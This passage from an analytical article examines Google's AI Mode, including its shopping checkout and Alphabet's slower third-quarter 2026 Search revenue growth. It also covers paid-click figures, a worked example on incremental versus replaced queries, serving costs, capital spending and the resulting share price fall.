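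Google's checkout also differs from OpenAI's in ways that should help Google. Walmart's customers often buy many things at once, so a one-item checkout suits them badly. Google added multi-item carts in May. Its shoppers can keep their member benefits at some shops, and many already have a card in Google Wallet. A shop can also have the cart sent to its own site instead of using Google's checkout, roughly the flexibility OpenAI decided its first version lacked.

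People may still prefer to pay on a site they know. A Walmart customer has an order history there, a familiar returns process and perhaps a membership. Google's checkout moves that customer's payment to another site, as ChatGPT's did. This should matter less when the seller is a small Etsy shop the customer has never heard of, because Google may be the more familiar name. If so, the checkout would help unknown shops more than the famous ones on Google's list.

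Walmart joined Google's cart about seven months after Danker's remarks, so it evidently hadn't given up on all checkouts outside its own site. But joining is cheap for a company of Walmart's size, and it may be relying on the option to send shoppers back to its own site. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Walmart's offering in Gemini would at first exclude fresh and frozen food and anything from outside sellers on its marketplace. These early limits would affect any results, since shoppers couldn't have used it for an ordinary weekly shop.

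## What AI Mode earns and what it costs

Alphabet doesn't publish AI Mode's revenue separately. It includes that revenue in a figure called "Google Search & other", which also covers ordinary search and ads in places such as Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. Outsiders have to estimate AI Mode's revenue from changes in that total and from executives' remarks to investors.

The total was 17% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Annual growth rose to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, as Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, and was 17% again in the second. AI Mode was spreading around the world during those quarters, so its expansion doesn't automatically slow Alphabet's revenue growth.

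Revenue growth fell to 12% in the third quarter. Revenue was $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which took the figure from Alphabet's earnings release. That was barely more than the previous quarter's $63.27 billion, but $1.5 billion less than analysts had expected.

### Alphabet's reasons for the slowdown

On the earnings call of 28 October, Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. An analyst asked why revenue wasn't keeping up. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* that Schindler named AI Mode as one cause, because of "the lower monetization we were seeing" there, but put other causes ahead of it. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, added another cause.

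| Cause | How it slowed growth | When the effect should fade |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Sales abroad converted into fewer dollars | Within about a year, if exchange rates hold steady |
| Asia-Pacific retailers | The EU ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels, which hurt retailers that advertise to Europeans | Within about a year, though the lost spending may not return |
| World Cup | Media and entertainment companies had spent heavily the quarter before | Already past |
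| AI Mode | More searches took place where Google earns less | When AI Mode's ads catch up, if they do |
| Tougher comparison | Search had sped up in late 2025, so there was more to beat | After the fourth quarter, at the earliest |

(The last column is mostly inference. Ashkenazi did say that the tougher comparison would continue in the fourth quarter.)

Schindler didn't say how much of the slowdown AI Mode had caused, but his and Ashkenazi's remarks imply a rough upper limit. Growth fell by five percentage points between the second and third quarters. Ashkenazi attributed about three points to the tougher comparison, leaving two for Schindler's four causes. Schindler called currency the "single largest driver", so AI Mode can't have accounted for more than one point, or about $570 million for the quarter.

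This estimate assumes that nothing else raised growth at the same time. It also requires a charitable reading of the two executives' statements, because if the comparison lowered growth by three points, it was the largest cause, not currency. Schindler may have left the comparison out of his ranking. The limit applies only to the change since the second quarter, when AI Mode may already have been holding revenue back.

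In 2025 Schindler had told investors that AI Overviews earned at about the same rate as ordinary search. The two statements are compatible because an AI Overview sits on an ordinary results page, which still has room for its usual ads, whereas an AI Mode answer replaces that page. But investors who had taken the earlier statement as a forecast for all AI search now had reason to lower their expectations.

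The types of questions people ask may also explain some of the gap. Schindler described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", meaning that people ask them before they have decided what to buy. Someone comparing types of mattress is worth less to a mattress shop today than someone searching for a particular model. AI Mode could therefore earn less per query even if its ads worked as well as those in ordinary search.

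Schindler told investors that AI Mode's monetization would improve over time. Google was extending the ads to more queries by adding countries and showing ads after follow-up questions in the US.

### More clicks, at slightly higher prices

Alphabet left two numbers out of its earnings release but included them in its quarterly filing with US regulators. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that ad clicks in Google Search & other rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%.

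An 8% rise in clicks and a 4% rise in the price per click together account for the 12% increase. Suppose 100 clicks a year ago cost $1.00 each, for a total of $100. Now 108 clicks cost $1.04 each, for a total of $112.32.

In the first nine months of 2026, clicks were up 11% and their price was again up 4%. Those months include the weak third quarter, so clicks must have grown by roughly 12% or 13% in the first half, which means the slowdown was mainly in the number of clicks.

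Searches were growing faster than before while paid clicks were growing more slowly. This fits the AI Mode explanation fairly well, since it would happen if many of the new searches were somewhere people rarely click on ads.

The figures are harder to explain if currency was the main cause. When the euro or the yen weakens, a click in Germany or Japan is worth fewer dollars, but the number of clicks stays the same. A large currency effect should therefore have shown up as slower growth in the price per click. Such an effect could still be hidden if advertisers were bidding more in their own currencies, or if rounding has obscured a percentage point or so. Alphabet could clear this up by reporting Search revenue growth at constant exchange rates, as it did for the whole company's revenue in February.

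None of this isolates the effect of AI Mode, since retailers that cut their budgets and broadcasters that stopped promoting the World Cup would have received fewer clicks even without it.

### Extra searches and replaced searches

Schindler's main defense of AI Mode was that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental", as TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reported. An incremental query is one the person would not otherwise have made on Google. Alphabet has made milder versions of this claim for a year. On the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, Pichai said that AI Mode was already increasing the total number of searches, and he repeated the point in July 2026.

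In an invented example, Google starts with 95 ordinary queries that earn 1 each and five AI Mode queries that earn 0.6 each, for a total of 98. Then people make fifteen more queries in AI Mode.

| | Ordinary queries | AI Mode queries | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95 | 5 | 98 |
| All fifteen are extra | 95 | 20 | 107 |
| All fifteen replace ordinary queries | 80 | 20 | 92 |

AI Mode has the same number of queries and earns the same amount from each in both outcomes, but Google's revenue rises by 9% in one and falls by 6% in the other. Average revenue per query falls in both, from 0.98 to about 0.93 or 0.92, so the drop barely helps to tell them apart.

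Schindler's "majority" puts Google somewhere between these extremes. If eight of the fifteen queries are extra and seven are replacements, revenue comes to 100, a small gain. But this result depends on the 0.6, which is made up. If an AI Mode query earned only 0.3, revenue would fall from 96.5 to 94, even though most of the new queries would still be extra.

The more AI Mode earns per query, the more ordinary queries it can replace without reducing Google's revenue. If an AI Mode query earns 0.6 times as much as the ordinary query it replaces, revenue grows as long as more than 40% of the new queries are extra, meaning they don't replace ordinary ones. At 0.3 times, more than 70% have to be extra. If only a bare majority are extra, revenue grows only if an AI Mode query earns at least half as much as an ordinary one, and Alphabet hasn't said whether it does.

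Follow-up questions also complicate the count of incremental queries. A person who once typed "best foldable phone" into ordinary search might now ask AI Mode three questions about foldable phones. If Alphabet counts each question as a query, two of the three are incremental, although the person still wants only one phone. At 0.3 each, the three questions bring Google 0.9, compared with 1 for the single search. Alphabet doesn't appear to have explained whether it counts follow-up questions as incremental queries.

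The example also treats all ordinary queries as equally valuable, even though many show no ads. Google loses no ad revenue when AI Mode takes over a question about the height of a mountain, but it may lose a good deal when AI Mode takes over a search for car insurance.

### The figures that would settle it

To apply the example to the real business, investors would need AI Mode's share of all queries, its revenue per query compared with ordinary search, and the percentage of its queries that are extra, along with an explanation of how Google counts them. They have none of these. Alphabet hasn't even published the growth rate of total queries, saying only that it is the highest in five years.

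It would also help to compare revenue per query in AI Mode and regular Search for the same kinds of questions. If AI Mode earns less from people looking for a plumber, the layout or the ads are probably the cause. Google has much less to worry about if AI Mode's average is lower only because people also ask it to plan lessons and write poems.

Google could replace most of these figures by withholding AI Mode from a random group of people for several months and comparing its total ad revenue per person in that group with its revenue per person from everyone else. The comparison would account for extra queries, replaced queries and any odd effects of counting, as well as the benefit Schindler claims for upper-funnel questions. For example, someone may research mattresses in AI Mode in March without clicking on anything, then search for a particular model in April and click on an ad. That click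 is counted under ordinary search when revenue is measured per query, but revenue per person would include it whichever part of Google it came from.

Google may have tried something of this sort in the days after the results. On 30 October a user, Len Raleigh, reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from Google's search bar in one Chrome session but not in others. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, traces how this single post became news of a test and then a possible sign of retreat. Schwartz couldn't reproduce the change, and Google hasn't commented. Hiding the button from some people would be a sensible way to measure how AI Mode affects their searching, though an imperfect one because they could still reach it by other routes. A retreat seems unlikely, since Google expanded AI Mode's ads that same week.

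### The cost of producing an answer

Query fan-out and a written answer take more computing than a list of links. In February, Alphabet said that it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025 by changing the models and making better use of its hardware. At that rate, the same budget would pay for about four and a half times as much work at the end of the year as at the start.

Pichai didn't define the unit, which may be a token. The figure also covers Gemini in general. Newer models often generate more text as they reason through a question, so the cost of a whole answer may have fallen by less. In July, Pichai made a more relevant but vaguer claim that the cost of an AI Mode response was the lowest since launch. The total cost could still have risen, because daily AI Mode queries per user in the US had doubled between launch and February, and the number of users was growing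 too.

Cheaper answers lower the share of AI Mode queries that must be extra, rather than replace ordinary searches, for Google to break even. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an AI Mode answer costs 0.2 to produce and an ordinary results page costs almost nothing. Each AI Mode query then leaves a profit of 0.4 instead of 0.6, so 60% of them would have to be extra. If the cost falls by 78%, to 0.044, the required share drops to about 44%. Even if answers were free, it would still be 40%, and only higher ad revenue could reduce it further.

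The example also leaves out what else Google could do with its chips. Pichai said in July that the company still couldn't meet demand for its AI services. An hour of computing used for AI Mode may be an hour that Google can't sell to a cloud customer. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion in the third quarter, on revenue that doubled to $30.71 billion. To the extent that the same hardware can do both jobs, the cost of an AI Mode answer includes this lost business, which wouldn't appear in any figure for the cost of serving Gemini.

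### Capital spending and free cash flow

Alphabet's spending on data centers, servers and chips rose every quarter while the unit cost fell. The amounts come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

| Quarter | Growth in Search revenue | Capital spending | Growth in capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 17% | $27.9 billion | 95% |
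| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | $35.7 billion | 107% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17% | $44.9 billion | 100% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% | $51.4 billion | 114% |

In February Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. By October it had raised the plan to $195 billion to $205 billion, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months of the year. Ashkenazi expects spending to increase significantly again in 2027.

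In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was about minus $9.1 billion, negative for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet more than covered the shortfall by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares, whereas a year earlier it was buying back shares.

The same spending also pays for training new models, the Gemini app and the cloud business, and Alphabet doesn't say how much of it serves Search, so the shortfall can't all be counted as a cost of AI Mode. Some of it also came from changes in inventory and in the timing of items such as bills and taxes, which used $17.4 billion in cash after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If these items had added the same amount again, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion positive, even with the record spending. Alphabet didn't explain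 the increase in inventory, but much of the inventory may consist of AI chips that Google plans to sell to other companies, since it has begun selling complete systems of them.

The connection with AI Mode is less direct. Search has long paid for Alphabet's other projects, so a weaker search business would matter more now than when Alphabet had money to spare. Profits show little sign of such weakness so far. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion, a margin of about 41%, close to the 42% of the last quarter of 2025.

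The cost of this year's equipment will reduce Alphabet's profits gradually, because depreciation spreads the cost of a server over the years the company expects to use it. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% from a year earlier, while its capital spending more than doubled. Depreciation will therefore keep rising for some time even if Alphabet stops increasing its spending, and some of it will reduce Search's profits.

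### The share price on 29 October

Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $324.89 on 28 October, before the results came out. The next day they closed 12.6% lower, at $283.82. It was their worst day since the company went public as Google in 2004, and the drop cut Alphabet's market value by about $482 billion.

Investors learned a lot of bad news within a few hours besides Schindler's remark about AI Mode, which many headlines connected with the fall. Earnings were $2.12 per share, compared with the roughly $3.01 analysts had expected. An $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies reduced earnings by 55 cents per share, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). Without that loss, earnings would have been $2.67, still well below expectations. Total revenue was slightly below expectations, and YouTube's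 ad revenue grew more slowly than some analysts had hoped. Free cash flow was negative, and Ashkenazi confirmed that spending would rise again in 2027. TechSpot discussed the results in the context of wider fears of an AI bubble.

Within Search, too, investors were reacting to more than AI Mode. They would have disliked 12% growth whatever the cause, and Schindler attributed most of the slowdown to other factors.

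Even if AI Mode cost Google at most $570 million in the quarter, or a little over $2 billion in a year, it may well have contributed a large part of the $482 billion fall, because a share price reflects what investors expect over many years. An investor who thought that AI Mode would eventually take over most searches, and would go on earning less from them, could reasonably have marked the shares down by far more than the current loss. But nobody can calculate AI Mode's part of the fall from the share price.

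### Whether AI Mode's ads can catch up

David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, was impressed by the cloud results but not by Search. He told the Associated Press that "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating" at a time when the market was worried about AI eating into the search business.

Duane Forrester, who writes about search marketing, has a more specific reason to be skeptical. In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026), he argues that every reason Google gave for the slowdown is temporary except one, which is evidently AI Mode. The effects of exchange rates and the World Cup will pass, but people who have become used to asking AI Mode long questions probably won't go back to typing three words.

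Forrester is right that the habit is likely to last, but the low earnings may not, because Google has only recently begun to show ads widely in AI Mode. Outside the US, it had shown almost none before the end of October. Most of the world's AI Mode queries could therefore earn almost nothing from ads throughout the third quarter, so AI Mode was unlikely to match ordinary search's earnings.

Ehsan leans toward optimism, partly because currency, the largest drag by Schindler's account, has nothing to do with AI. Schindler argues that people are asking Google questions it never used to get, and that ads for these will follow. Alphabet has also closed a similar gap before. In 2022 it told investors that Shorts, YouTube's short videos, were holding back revenue growth as people spent more of their time on them. By February 2026, ads on Shorts earned more per hour of viewing than YouTube's traditional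 ads in several countries, including the US.

The comparison with Shorts is encouraging but not very close. YouTube can put an ad between two short videos without making either of them worse. In AI Mode, a good answer can leave the reader with no reason to click on anything, and an ad that interrupts the answer may make the reader trust Google less.

AI Mode's ads would also have to improve quickly, because its share of searches is growing. In the invented example where all fifteen new queries replace ordinary ones, Google needs to earn 0.9 from each AI Mode query, up from 0.6, to keep its revenue at 98. If eight of the fifteen were extra queries, 0.5 from each AI Mode query would be enough. So the sceptics' case is strongest if AI Mode mostly replaces searches that earned well, and the optimists need Schindler's claim about incremental queries to hold for shopping as well as schoolwork.

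The next quarter's growth rate may not help much in choosing between them, because Ashkenazi has warned that the comparison with 2025 will be difficult again, and the new ads will have run in the ten additional countries for only about two months. The number of paid clicks would be more informative. If searches keep growing at the current pace and clicks begin to grow faster, Google is probably finding ways to advertise in AI Mode. If click growth slows further after the effects of the World Cup and the EU's customs change have passed, AI Mode will be a more likely explanation than it was in October.
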